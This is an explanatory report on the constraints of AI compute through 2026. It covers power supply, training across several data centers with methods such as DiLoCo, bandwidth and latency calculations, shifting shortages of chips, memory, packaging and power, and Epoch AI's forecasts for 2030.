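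Evidence from 2026 supports the pessimists on grid connections. Utilities have missed promised dates, and large transformers take years to arrive. Eastmoney's *IEA预警电力需求急剧上升 未来数据中心供电模式和技术风向是啥* (2026) cites a report that nearly half the US data centers planned for 2026 face delay or cancellation, partly because of shortages of transformers and batteries. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think headlines about delays are often overblown. Even if half the planned projects slipped, the rest could still make 2026 a record year, because developers announce far more than they build.

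The evidence so far favors Epoch AI's view of the national total. Developers have found more on-site power equipment than many people expected, and TSMC's inspections of US data center construction and power supply encouraged it to build more fabs. Makers of memory and leading-edge chips have also sold nearly all they can produce, which would be surprising if their customers couldn't power the chips.

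Getting power will be harder in 2027 and 2028, when the grid has no spare accredited capacity and few large gas plants are ready. Small turbines and engines ordered in late 2025 should arrive between late 2026 and late 2028, in time for many of the sites that need them. But a site that has given up its place in the grid queue will have no other source of power if its turbines are late.

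## Can links between sites make up for scarce power at one site?

A developer that can't get 5 gigawatts at one site may be able to get 500 megawatts at each of ten sites. Sites in different regions can draw on separate grids, and utilities are often more willing to supply several modest loads than one huge one. But to train one model across all ten sites, the developer has to connect them with a long-distance network and tolerate the time signals take to cross it.

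Epoch AI projects that the largest training runs will need 4–16 gigawatts by 2030. In 2024 it estimated that a single campus could have 1–5 gigawatts by then, and that one company could get 2–45 gigawatts for a run by combining sites across the United States. A long-distance network would let the company train one model on all its chips while putting new ones wherever power is available.

Data parallelism is the simplest way to divide training between sites, because the sites need to exchange gradients only once per step. Tensor and expert parallelism, which need far more frequent exchanges, can stay inside each site.

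### How bandwidth and distance limit an exchange

Epoch AI's 2024 example is a model with 16 trillion weights and 8-bit gradients. In an all-reduce around a ring of sites, each site sends about two numbers per weight. If it sends them through one switch with a bandwidth of 51.2 terabits per second, the transfer takes:

2 × 16 trillion × 8 bits / 51.2 trillion bits per second = 5 seconds

Distance between sites adds a delay. Light travels through optical fiber at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so a signal takes 0.055 seconds to go around an 11,000-kilometer loop, a high estimate of the length needed to connect the major US data centers. The all-reduce needs two trips around the loop, which take 0.11 seconds.

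| Bandwidth | Transfer | Signal delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51.2 terabits per second | 5.0 s | 0.11 s | 5.1 s |
| 4 petabits (4,000 terabits) per second | 0.064 s | 0.11 s | 0.17 s |
| 20 petabits per second | 0.013 s | 0.11 s | 0.12 s |

At about 2.3 petabits per second, the transfer takes as long as the delay. Beyond that, extra bandwidth helps less and less, and the total time cannot fall below 0.11 seconds. The developer then has to do more computing between exchanges, by using larger batches or exchanging updates less often.

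The delay still allows very large training runs. A 300-day run could include about 240 million exchanges of 0.11 seconds each. With 60 million tokens per batch, that would be enough for a run of 6 × 10^31 FLOP. Even the single switch would allow about 3 × 10^28 FLOP, or about 30 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

Epoch AI judged power harder to get than bandwidth because a company can multiply bandwidth by adding switches and fiber pairs to the same route. Adding a few gigawatts of power can take years. Based on an existing Google network, Epoch AI expected 8–32 switches to handle the traffic between each pair of sites. It expected each switch to reach 380–850 terabits per second by 2030. From these estimates, it forecast 4–20 petabits per second. Reaching 4 petabits per second would take about 40 of the largest switch chips now available.

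### A 10-gigawatt training run on 23 sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (October 2025) describes a more detailed design that spreads 10 gigawatts over 23 sites in the eastern half of the United States. Each site is beside a gas plant with 300–800 megawatts of capacity that it rarely uses. The plant with the most spare capacity, in Maryland, generates only 2% of what it could in a year. These particular plants probably wouldn't commit so much capacity to data centers, but they suggest how much power might be available nearby.

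The sites would hold about 3.7 million GPUs and use 5 × 10^28 FLOP to train a mixture-of-experts model with 72 trillion weights in 100 days. A 4,800-kilometer ring of fiber would join them, with 6 petabits per second in each direction between neighboring sites. That is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable.

At 16 bits per weight, the gradients come to about 1.15 petabits. The sites send data both ways around the ring at once, so each link carries this amount once in each direction. The transfer takes 0.19 seconds, and the signal delay adds 0.024 seconds. Computing each batch takes 4.8 seconds, so even if computing paused during each exchange, the exchanges would lengthen the run by less than 5%, or under five days.

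Epoch AI puts the cost of the network at $410 million, with $290 million for laying fiber and $120 million for switches. The buildings would cost about $90 billion and the racks another $150 billion. But the network estimate doesn't seem to include long-distance transceivers. The ring would need roughly 345,000 of them, each running at 800 gigabits per second. If they cost $5,000–10,000 apiece, which is only a guess, they would add $1.7–3.5 billion. The network would then cost several times Epoch AI's figure, but less than 2% of the total for buildings and racks. Getting the transceivers delivered might be a bigger problem than their price, because lasers are in short supply.

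The 5% figure depends on a batch of 1.1 billion tokens, which Epoch AI extrapolated from research on smaller training runs. DeepSeek-V3's largest batch was 63 million tokens. If much larger batches proved wasteful, each step would take less than 0.3 seconds to compute, and exchanges of 0.22 seconds would lengthen the run by about 80% unless they overlapped with computing. Uncertainty about useful batch sizes therefore affects this design much more than the cost of fiber does.

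Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses anyway. Each long link adds a point of failure and complicates the software for scheduling work and saving progress. Laying fiber across state lines also requires permits. A single campus can adopt future training methods that need more communication, which a scattered cluster might not be able to run. Epoch AI therefore expects most sites to have up to a gigawatt or so, with companies linking several of them mainly for clusters above 10 gigawatts.

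### Training with fewer exchanges

A developer can also reduce the need for bandwidth by changing the training method. The best-known approach is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced at Google DeepMind. It works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same weights.
2. Each site trains on its own data for a number of "inner" steps, *H*, without contacting the others.
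3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the starting weights and sends the difference.
4. The system averages the differences to get an "outer gradient":

   Δ = (1/*M*) Σ (θ<sub>start</sub> − θ<sub>*m*</sub>)

Here *M* is the number of sites and θ<sub>*m*</sub> is the weights that site *m* has reached.
5. The system uses this gradient to update the starting weights. The update includes momentum, so it partly continues in the direction of earlier ones. All sites then resume training from the updated weights.

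If the sites in the 16-trillion-weight example exchanged updates every 100 steps, the 5-second transfer would average 0.05 seconds per step and the signal delay would average about 0.001 seconds. A single switch would then delay training less than a 20-petabit link does when the sites exchange updates at every step.

Basic DiLoCo leaves the network quiet for long periods, then sends all the weights in a burst. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the weights into fragments and sends them at different times. The chips keep computing while a fragment is in transit and apply the result a few steps late. Streaming DiLoCo also compresses each number in the update to 4 bits. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the combined reduction in bandwidth at about 100-fold compared with ordinary data parallelism.

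These methods don't give exactly the same result as ordinary training, because the copies of the model diverge between exchanges. The main open question is how much this harms the model, especially with many sites.

### How much quality does it cost?

Douillard, Feng and colleagues found that eight groups of chips could match ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) reports that larger models, with 4 billion and 10 billion weights, made slightly better predictions than models trained with ordinary data parallelism, with over 100 times less communication during training.

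However, Epoch AI calculates from the same research's results that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. This is consistent with the better predictions because Epoch AI compares against DiLoCo on one site, not ordinary training. If each doubling of the number of sites loses the same share of the remaining compute, two sites would lose about 13% and 23 sites about 45%.

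Google's newest version, Decoupled DiLoCo, also lets sites run at different speeds. A central program combines updates from whichever sites are ready, so one slow or broken site doesn't hold up the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports tests with eight groups of chips on ordinary models of up to 9 billion weights and on mixture-of-experts models that use up to 3.8 billion weights per token. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for conventional training that can continue without failed chips.

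*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google's summary of the work, reports average benchmark scores of 64.1% for the new method and 64.4% for conventional training. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth instead of 198. Each fragment crosses the network only once every 24 steps, and 4-bit compression makes it four times smaller. Together these reduce the bandwidth needed by a factor of 96, and overlapping the transfers with computing probably accounts for the rest of the reduction.

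The similar scores don't rule out a loss as large as Epoch AI's. When Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion weights on five times as much text, its average score on text benchmarks rose by only 2.7 points. Losing a third of the compute might therefore lower the score by well under a point, and scores can vary by that much between similar runs. With 16 groups of chips, the same size of model did slightly worse, although the researchers expect larger models and more training data to reduce the gap.

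Google has also tried the method over real distances, training a 12-billion-weight model with eight groups of chips in four US regions, over links of 2–5 gigabits per second. At 16 bits per weight, an average fragment of the model is 8 gigabits, so it takes 2–4 seconds to send. The transfers finished while the chips were computing, and training ran at about the same speed as in a single data center. Conventional training over the same links was more than 20 times slower, but Douillard, Rush and colleagues call this comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large run would have arranged more bandwidth.

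If the method worked equally well for the 72-trillion-weight model, each link would need only about 2.5 terabits per second instead of 6,000. That is a long extrapolation, because the model is 6,000 times larger than the one Google trained. Even if the method did work at that scale, a company that could lay the fiber might still choose to, because spending a few billion dollars on a network makes sense if it prevents a $240 billion cluster from losing even 5% of its useful compute. Methods like DiLoCo are more valuable to companies that can't get the fiber in time, or that want to use spare chips at distant sites for a few weeks.

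Compression has limits too. Using 4-bit updates raised the prediction error of Google's 2-billion-weight model by only 0.09%, but 2-bit updates raised it by 32% and 1-bit updates by 83%. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated training over 1,000 kilometers of fiber and found that a very small model needed 5 bits per number. A language model with 70 million weights tolerated 1 bit, but Reddy tested only the early part of its training. The simulations also suggest that a link could be down for 2% of exchanges without much harm, while telecom links aim for 99.999% availability. But designing links for the lower standard would add only about 6% to their capacity, so most of the gain comes from sending fewer bits.

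Some problems remain even with infrequent exchanges. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* describes DiLoCo's exchanges as still heavy on bandwidth and easily disrupted by slow sites. Its proposed method requires the weights to match only approximately across sites, but the published tests cover only models with up to about a billion weights. Developers who rent cloud machines instead of owning a network may also face high data-transfer fees, which exceeded the cost of the machines in measurements cited by *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026).

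### What companies have built

Microsoft's long-distance AI network, the most prominent of its kind, links Fairwater data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometers) apart according to GeekWire. A signal would take about 11 milliseconds to make the round trip if the fiber ran straight. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of a single facility. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Microsoft spread Fairwater over several regions to get enough power, and the whole network will use multiple gigawatts.

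The Atlanta site opened in October 2025. Microsoft added 120,000 miles of fiber to its AI network in a year, some of it newly laid and some bought years earlier, according to the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* reports that this expanded the network, which carries only AI traffic, by more than 25%.

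Microsoft's announcement doesn't give the bandwidth between the two sites, but the fiber mileage can be used to estimate a rough upper limit. The industry usually counts each strand in a cable separately, so if all 120,000 miles ran between Wisconsin and Atlanta, there would be about 170 strands. With the equipment in Epoch AI's design, they could carry roughly 4 petabits per second. The new fiber also serves other routes, so the actual bandwidth is probably much lower.

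The cost is also uncertain. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis saying that Microsoft had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fiber companies to connect its data centers. That is about 25 times Epoch AI's estimate for its hypothetical ring. The deals may cover many more routes and years of service, but they suggest that real networks can cost far more than Epoch AI's estimate.

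Other companies are building shorter links or preparing equipment. The cloud company WhiteFiber has joined two sites 83 kilometers apart, with 136 terabits per second of bandwidth and a round trip of 0.9 milliseconds, according to WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026). DriveNets supplied the network and calls the result the first commercial cluster of its kind, Telecompaper's *DriveNets partners WhiteFiber to deploy logical AI supercluster* reports. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, names Google, Cisco and Marvell among the companies targeting networks between regions.

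Confirmed cases of training across sites are fewer and mostly smaller:

| Model | Sites | Status |
|---|---|---|
| First Gemini | Several Google data centers; number and distances unknown | Finished model |
| Gemini 2.5 | Nearby Google buildings, perhaps on one campus | Finished model |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Two data centers about 1,000 km apart | Nvidia test |
| Google's 12-billion-weight model | Four US regions | Research run |
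| Fairwater | Wisconsin and Atlanta | Linked; Microsoft's announcement names no model trained across both |

Nvidia's test is the closest to a frontier training run over a long distance. AIgazine reports that it ran at over 96% of the speed of training at one site. Google could go further by linking data centers it already has. SemiAnalysis pointed out in 2024 that connecting those in Ohio with those in Iowa and Nebraska would provide several gigawatts for a single model.

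Training over the ordinary internet is much further behind. One of the largest such runs, INTELLECT-1, trained a 10-billion-weight model using about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than one ten-thousandth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Its participants computed for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent seven minutes exchanging updates.

### Reinforcement learning and inference

Inference is far easier to spread across sites than training, because each site can answer requests with its own copy of the model. The text takes very little bandwidth. A Vera Rubin rack producing 48,929 tokens per second, at about four bytes per token, sends out only 1.6 megabits per second, so fifty thousand racks would send about 80 gigabits per second. Even if users sent a hundred times as much text as they got back, the traffic for all the sites together would be about 8 terabits per second, compared with 6,000 terabits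 per second on each link of Epoch AI's training network.

Distance hardly matters to users either, since the few dozen milliseconds it adds are short compared with the time a model takes to begin its answer. The main complication is moving the stored context of a long task between sites. Context for about 200,000 tokens fills 14 gigabytes, which takes about a second to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. Operators can avoid most of these transfers by keeping each task at the site where it began.

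Reinforcement learning lies in between. The model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the training chips adjust the weights to make successful behavior more likely. Generating the attempts is a form of inference and often takes most of the computing time. Developers can spread that part over many sites, as long as they keep sending those sites updated weights.

In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the sites keep generating attempts with weights that are typically two to five steps old while the next update is on its way. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights would take 80 seconds to cross a 100-gigabit link, which is tolerable if the attempts last several minutes. Prime Intellect, a company that organizes decentralized training, used this method for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-weight model. More than 800 machines generated attempts, and together they did about four times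 as much computing as the machines that updated the weights.

A company with one large campus and several small ones can therefore update the weights at the large campus and use the others for inference and generating attempts. This frees power at the large campus for the work that is hardest to split, and needs far less fiber than training across all the sites. Microsoft describes Fairwater partly as a way to assign different kinds of work to different sites. According to TechInformed, the network supports OpenAI, Microsoft's own AI research team and its Copilot assistants.

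## How has the shortage moved between layers since 2023?

Long-distance links help a company that has plenty of chips but too little power at any one site, though they don't help one that can't buy chips. AI companies have had both problems since 2023. Packaging and memory limited chip supply first, a lack of powered buildings became a common problem in 2024 and 2025, and by 2026 TSMC couldn't make enough chips. These periods overlap, and companies have sometimes disagreed in the same month about what was scarce.

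### Signs of a scarce layer

Idle stock is the most direct sign of which layer is short. An owner with chips sitting in a warehouse is short of something needed to run them, such as power or a finished building, while an owner with an empty powered hall is short of chips. But some chips are always in transit or waiting for installation. The world added roughly 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025. If each took two months to install, about 1.7 million would have been waiting at any time, even with ample power.

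Scarcity also tends to raise prices, unless the seller holds them down. Wei told shareholders in June 2026 that TSMC would keep its prices stable (Morales, 2026, *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, ‘It will be a long time’*). Profit margins can still reflect scarcity when prices are stable. TSMC's gross margin rose from 59.0% in the last quarter of 2024 to 62.3% a year later (TSMC, 2026), and it reached almost 68% in the second quarter of 2026. It then slipped to 66.4%, but 张 reports that the company blamed the cost of starting N2 production, so the fall doesn't mean that the shortage had eased. Margins are also an imperfect sign of scarcity, because they rise when factories are fuller and more productive.

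Delivery times lengthen when orders exceed capacity, but the layer with the longest queue isn't always the one that delays a project. A developer that ordered its transformers in 2023 can ignore a queue that now runs to 2029. Duplicate orders can also make a queue look longer than it is.

Most claims about the bottleneck come from people with something to gain. A supplier that calls its product scarce encourages customers to sign long contracts and investors to buy its shares. A buyer that blames a power shortage can explain slow growth without admitting that it ordered too few chips. Research firms sell forecasts of the next shortage. Admissions that hurt the speaker deserve more weight. In July, for example, Wei said that TSMC's packaging was limiting its customers' growth, which gave those customers a reason to try Intel.

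### Packaging and memory, 2023–2024

The rush for H100s in 2023 strained the supply of packaging and HBM much more than TSMC's leading-edge fabs, where AI chips used only a small share of the wafers. The largest US designers of AI chips took most of the packaging and HBM. Every accelerator needs both, so it is hard to tell which was scarcer at any moment.

TSMC expanded packaging capacity quickly, but its total investment fell in both 2023 and 2024, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. That did little harm at the time, since AI chip designers could outbid phone makers for wafers. But a new fab takes years to build, so lower spending in those years meant fewer wafers in 2026.

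### Powered buildings, 2024–2025

As companies got more chips, they began to run short of places to put them. xAI's first Colossus site opened in 2024 with only 8 megawatts from the grid, and in March 2025 CSIS called electricity the tightest limit on US computing capacity.

The best-known evidence comes from a podcast at the end of October 2025 with Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and OpenAI's Sam Altman. Techzine's *Satya Nadella* reports that when the host asked about the chance of a compute surplus in the next two or three years, Nadella replied that the biggest problem was power, along with finishing buildings near it quickly enough. TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory* quotes him as saying that a company could end up with "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", and that this was his problem at the time. He lacked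 "warm shells", buildings that already have power and the other equipment that chips need.

This was a rare admission of idle stock, which Microsoft's own decisions may have partly caused. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* reports that about a year earlier the company had paused much of its data center construction and slowed its commitments to OpenAI. SemiAnalysis had put the slowdown in Microsoft's own building at 1.5 gigawatts, enough for about 600,000 GPUs of 1,000 watts each. Redmond Magazine's *Generation AI* (2025) suggests instead that Microsoft slowed construction because it couldn't get power.

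SemiAnalysis' account seems more likely. Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon and Google all signed large contracts to supply OpenAI in 2025, so they evidently expected to find power. Still, the contracts don't guarantee that the data centers will be built, and Microsoft may have slowed down partly in places where utilities couldn't promise it a grid connection.

Chips were scarce at the same time. Two weeks before the podcast, TSMC told investors that wafer and packaging capacity for AI was very tight, according to VectorShift's summary of the call. Microsoft's CFO also reported that demand for its cloud exceeded supply, and Google's CFO expected the same through 2026. Microsoft could therefore have been short of buildings while TSMC was turning away orders from other companies.

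### Silicon in 2026

On TSMC's earnings call in January 2026, an analyst asked how the company accounted for data centers' electricity supply when planning new capacity. Chief executive C.C. Wei said he had asked cloud companies about their power supply (TSMC, 2026). They told him that they had started planning for it five or six years earlier, that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck", and that he should leave the other problems to them. Wei said TSMC had also looked into supplies of turbines, racks and cooling systems, and he was satisfied with what it found.

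Stratechery treats this as an admission that the industry lacked chips, not power. It is good evidence that large buyers wanted more chips than TSMC could make. But those buyers wanted Wei to build more fabs, so they had a reason to play down their other problems. Plans made in 2020 or 2021 also came before ChatGPT, so they can't have covered all the power that AI needed by 2026. Nadella had described the opposite problem less than three months earlier.

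More independent evidence came in March, when Chiam and colleagues concluded that a shortage of silicon had replaced packaging and power as the main constraint. Forecasts of Google's 2026 capital spending had roughly doubled, but extra money couldn't produce many more wafers that year. Wei said in January that TSMC's 2026 investment would add almost nothing to output that year and only a little in 2027. Most of the investment was meant to increase output in 2028 and 2029.

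By June, opinions about the main bottleneck differed again. *TSMC says AI demand is straining entire supply chain, not just chipmakers* (Chen, 2026) reports that Wei listed power, chip capacity, equipment and upstream suppliers as bottlenecks. Six days later, the same trade paper published *Power, not chips, is now the binding constraint for AI data centers* (Yu, 2026). Yu describes concern about whether electricity will be clean and arrive on time, not whether enough of it exists. For a developer waiting for a connection, the wait for power can be the tightest limit even while TSMC is sold out.

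### The position at the end of 2026

| Layer | Latest evidence | When supply might improve |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge wafers | Demand exceeds supply even after TSMC allows for power and customers' finances | New N3 fabs open in 2027 and 2028 |
| Memory | All three HBM makers have effectively sold out | Probably after 2027 |
| Packaging | Very tight in July | TSMC is adding lines, and rivals are taking some of the work |
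| Lasers | Lumentum has sold out until early 2029 | New plants take 3–5 years |
| Power | The US grid has almost no spare accredited capacity, but developers are still finding on-site equipment | Few new large gas plants before 2028 |

Chips and memory seem to be the most widespread limits. TSMC's inspectors found that US cloud companies were well prepared, and those companies are still buying every chip they can get. TSMC is investing more in response, including another $100 billion for the United States reported in early December (Deutscher, 2026, *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure*), but fabs started now won't help for several years.

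TSMC's findings are less reassuring about smaller developers, which may have worse access to power than the largest cloud companies. By June, builders had started work on only half of the US data centers due to open in 2026, according to ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США* (2026). A data center usually takes at least a year to build, so nearly all the others will be late. Some probably had no customer or no secure site from the start, and others may be waiting for equipment. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (2026) reports that the investor Reid Hoffman named electrical transformers as the main US bottleneck, ahead of chips.

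Microsoft's capital spending in the September quarter was $45.2 billion, below its forecast of more than $50 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). Late chips, late buildings or a change in payment timing could each explain the difference, so spending figures can't establish where the shortage is.

Money could also become the limit. 박 reports that Asian chip shares fell sharply on the day of TSMC's October call, partly because investors doubted that AI companies could keep financing their data centers. Chips, power and lasers could all become easier to get at once if buyers had to cut their orders.

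### How one shortage causes another

Companies spend most on whatever is scarce at the time, which can leave them short of something else later. TSMC added packaging lines quickly while its spending on fabs lagged behind demand. Wafers became the limit once packaging had started to catch up. When TSMC found ways to make more wafers in 2026, packaging ran short again.

Suppliers can also relieve one shortage by converting capacity that made something else, but this can create a new shortage for the same AI servers. Memory makers used most of their new capacity for HBM, leaving too little for the ordinary memory that AI servers also need. Each Vera processor in Nvidia's Rubin racks comes with 1,536 gigabytes of ordinary memory, three times as much as in the previous generation. A rack with 36 of these processors holds about 55 terabytes of ordinary memory and roughly 21 terabytes of HBM. Ordinary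 memory needs only a quarter to a third as much wafer area per bit, so the rack's ordinary memory takes up 67–89% as much wafer area as its HBM.

The shortage has also affected consumers. Evertiq's *Xbox* (2026) reports that the head of Microsoft's game console business described a "hardware component crisis" in an internal June memo. By October, Xbox was asking people for their spare consoles. Anderson's *Xbox Can't Sell Consoles, So It's Asking for Yours* (2026) points out that Microsoft's own purchases are part of the reason there is too little memory for new consoles.

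A shortage of power equipment can spread to chip factories. *AI's power crunch hits Taiwan* (Li, 2026) describes rising demand for the semiconductors that control electricity in data centers, at a time when chip factories were filling up and raising prices. These parts mostly come from older factories, so they compete for capacity less with accelerators than with other cheap chips that servers need.

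Over-ordering makes all of these shortages harder to judge. If a supplier fills only half of each order, a customer that needs 100 lasers has a reason to order 200. Once the supplier expands enough to fill every order, the customer will order only 100, so orders halve even though the customer's needs haven't changed. Suppliers know this and build less than their customers ask for, which makes a real shortage last longer. Contracts that require customers to pay even if they don't take the goods reduce the problem, because they make it expensive to exaggerate.

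The researcher Lennart Heim makes a similar point about suppliers' caution in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*. He says TSMC would go bankrupt if it built a factory without customers and couldn't keep it 80% full. That seems exaggerated for a company with about $126 billion in cash and securities, but Wei said in January that careless investment would be "a big disaster". Heim adds that turbine makers are equally wary after a decade of flat demand.

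A chip shortage increases the demand for power, because high rents make it worth running old, inefficient chips. An H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in October 2026 and needs about 1.7 kilowatts, including its share of the building's power use. That is about $1.60 of rent per kilowatt-hour, about 19 times the grid electricity price in Epoch AI's cost model. If new chips were plentiful, owners could replace the H100s and do the same work with much less power. High rents also let developers outbid other customers for turbines and engines.

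Late buildings are expensive for anyone whose chips have already arrived. At the late November price of $9.52 an hour per chip, the owner of 100,000 B200s would lose about $2.9 billion in rent over six months without power, assuming customers would have used the chips 70% of the time. Computing power per dollar has also been improving by 49% a year, so a competitor that buys six months later gets about 22% more for its money. Companies can avoid these losses by delaying their chip orders until a building is nearly ready, but then they may lose their place in the queue for chips.

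### Rents and usage limits

The rent for a chip in a data center pays for the processor, memory, network, building and power together. A high rent therefore shows that working compute is scarce, but not which layer is causing the shortage.

Rents for the H100, an older chip, have held up unusually well. Renting one cost about $3.50 an hour in 2024. If the rent had fallen as fast as computing per dollar improved, it would have been about $1.60 two years later, but customers paid $2.74 in October 2026. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different sources and may cover different kinds of contract. Chiam and colleagues also found in March 2026 that on-demand prices were rising even for chips of the H100's generation. They asked every specialist AI cloud company they knew for a small cluster, but other customers had already reserved everything.

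AI companies also rationed use of their own products. In late March 2026, some heavy users of Anthropic's Claude reported using up a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes. Anthropic told subscribers that their allowances would run out faster at peak times, and it stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. Weeks earlier, it had lowered a default setting for how much the model thinks. OpenAI began closing its video service, Sora, as its coding tool, Codex, reached four million developers a week.

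These limits are evidence of scarcity that doesn't appear in prices. Heim thinks AI companies would rather limit usage than charge more, so that everyone gets some access. But a company might limit heavy users on flat-rate plans even if it had spare chips, because they can cost more than their subscriptions bring in. Limits at peak times are stronger evidence of a chip shortage, since inference demand is highest when people are awake. A company can be short of chips during the day and have spare ones at night, which it can use for research.

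Anthropic's compute limits partly reflect how much it had ordered. Heim says that OpenAI had more money and more compute, while Anthropic had to weigh the risk of paying for capacity it wouldn't use. Demand for Claude then grew very quickly. Chiam and colleagues report that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose by $6 billion in February and would have risen further with more chips.

The Next Web reports that in 2026 Microsoft had to choose between serving its cloud customers and its own products, while Meta and SpaceX were renting out capacity. Meta and SpaceX may have had chips to spare, or they may have found that renting them out paid better than using them for their own projects.

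### One bottleneck or several?

In the fixed-proportions model, one input limits each site. World output is the sum over all sites, so chips can limit some sites while power limits others. Either more chips or more power would then raise the total, as long as they went to sites that were short of them. Microsoft's idle chips and TSMC's full order book in October 2025 fit this explanation better than a single worldwide bottleneck, because if power had been scarce everywhere, buyers would have had less reason to compete for TSMC's chips.

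Good planning also makes several layers scarce at the same time. A company that knows its chips will take a year to arrive tries to have the building, power and optical links ready in the same month as the chips. If it succeeds, it has little slack in any of them, and a delay to one can hold up the whole project. Each supplier therefore has some reason to believe its own product is the bottleneck.

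Chip shortages affect more companies than shortages in the other layers, because nearly every AI company depends on the same few factories for wafers, HBM and packaging. A late substation delays one site, and its owner can sometimes send the chips elsewhere, but no buyer can easily avoid a shortage of N3 wafers. Chips were therefore probably the tightest limit on the world's total AI compute in 2026, even though many individual projects were waiting for power.

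### The contrast with China

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and its AI developers have enough, as ruima argues. They are mainly short of advanced chips, largely because of US export controls on Nvidia's chips and on HBM.

When chips are the limit, wasting electricity raises costs without reducing output. Suppose a Chinese company has 1 gigawatt of power but can get only 200,000 H100-equivalents. At 1.4 kilowatts each, these would use 280 megawatts. If less efficient domestic chips needed twice as much, the company could still run all of them on 560 megawatts. An American company with a full 1-gigawatt site would lose half its computing power if it switched to the same chips. Huawei's system, which joins 384 chips with optical links, suits these conditions because it makes up for weaker chips by using more chips, transceivers and electricity.

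The same chip can therefore be worth much more to a Chinese developer than to an American one. An American developer that is short of power has little reason to fill a new site with H200s, because they support far fewer AI agents per megawatt than GB300s. A Chinese developer with spare power and no access to GB300s would gladly use them.

In January 2026, Stratechery reported that the US government was moving to let Nvidia sell H200s to China. A change in export rules can ease a shortage much faster than a new fab can, but manufacturers still have to make the chips. H200s don't use N3 wafers, and Amkor can package them without using TSMC's packaging lines. But they need HBM, so while memory makers are sold out, more H200s for China mean fewer accelerators for other buyers.

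## How much AI compute can be built by 2030?

Chips were probably the tightest limit on the world's AI compute in 2026, but something else could be by 2030. Late-2026 forecasts of power construction and spending imply that the world could have roughly 250–550 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2030, up from about 16 million running at the end of 2025. Most of the detailed forecasts come from one organization, Epoch AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

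### How Epoch AI combined the limits in 2024

In 2024 Epoch AI asked how large a single training run could be by 2030. It estimated the largest run that each possible limit would allow, then took the smallest. This is the same minimum rule, applied to one training run instead of the world's chips.

| Limit | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 | 1–5 GW |
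| Power at linked US sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 2–45 GW for one company |
| Chips | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 20–400 million H100-equivalents for one run |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 | Useful batch size grows with the model |

The power estimate starts with US data center capacity of about 40 gigawatts in 2024. At 15% growth a year, that would reach about 90 gigawatts by 2030. Other computing would need 60 gigawatts, leaving 30 for AI. Epoch AI guessed that the largest company would have a third of the AI capacity and could put 80% of its share into one training run, which comes to about 8 gigawatts. The wide range in the table comes from varying these inputs.

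Epoch AI assumed that chip production would grow by 30–100% a year and that chip speed would improve by 44% a year. In the middle case, chip supply could allow one training run to use 100 million H100-equivalents and reach 9 × 10^29 FLOP.

Epoch AI considered these limits together and concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP was likely to be feasible by 2030, with power the tightest limit and chips the next. Such a run would need about 6 gigawatts. It would use 5,000 times as much compute as training Llama 3.1 405B, which drew 27 megawatts, but Epoch AI expected better chips, 8-bit arithmetic and longer training to cut the power needed for a given amount of compute 24-fold. The largest runs in 2024 used around 5 × 10^25 FLOP and were growing fourfold a year, a trend that would also reach about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030.

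### What separate estimates miss

Estimating the lowest of several uncertain limits requires knowing how they are correlated. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the power supply will be enough for a given training run, and an 80% chance that the chip supply will be. The chance that both will be enough is 64% if the two are independent, but 80% if they always rise and fall together.

Epoch AI's model has a correlation of 0.5 between growth in power and growth in chip production, because companies that invest heavily in one will probably invest in the other. It also has a correlation of 0.5 between the length of training runs and the growth of each supply. Epoch AI's reason is that developers would train for longer if power or chips were scarce, but in that case the correlation should be negative. A positive correlation means that long runs tend to coincide with plentiful supplies, which makes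 the range of results too wide.

Correlations also can't capture how one layer responds to another. For example, an expected power shortage could lead TSMC to build fewer fabs or operators to buy more efficient chips. The forecast left out both responses and used a fixed trend for efficiency. It accounted for the bandwidth between data centers but not for whether manufacturers could make enough lasers.

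### Checking the forecast against 2026

| What Epoch AI assumed in 2024 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
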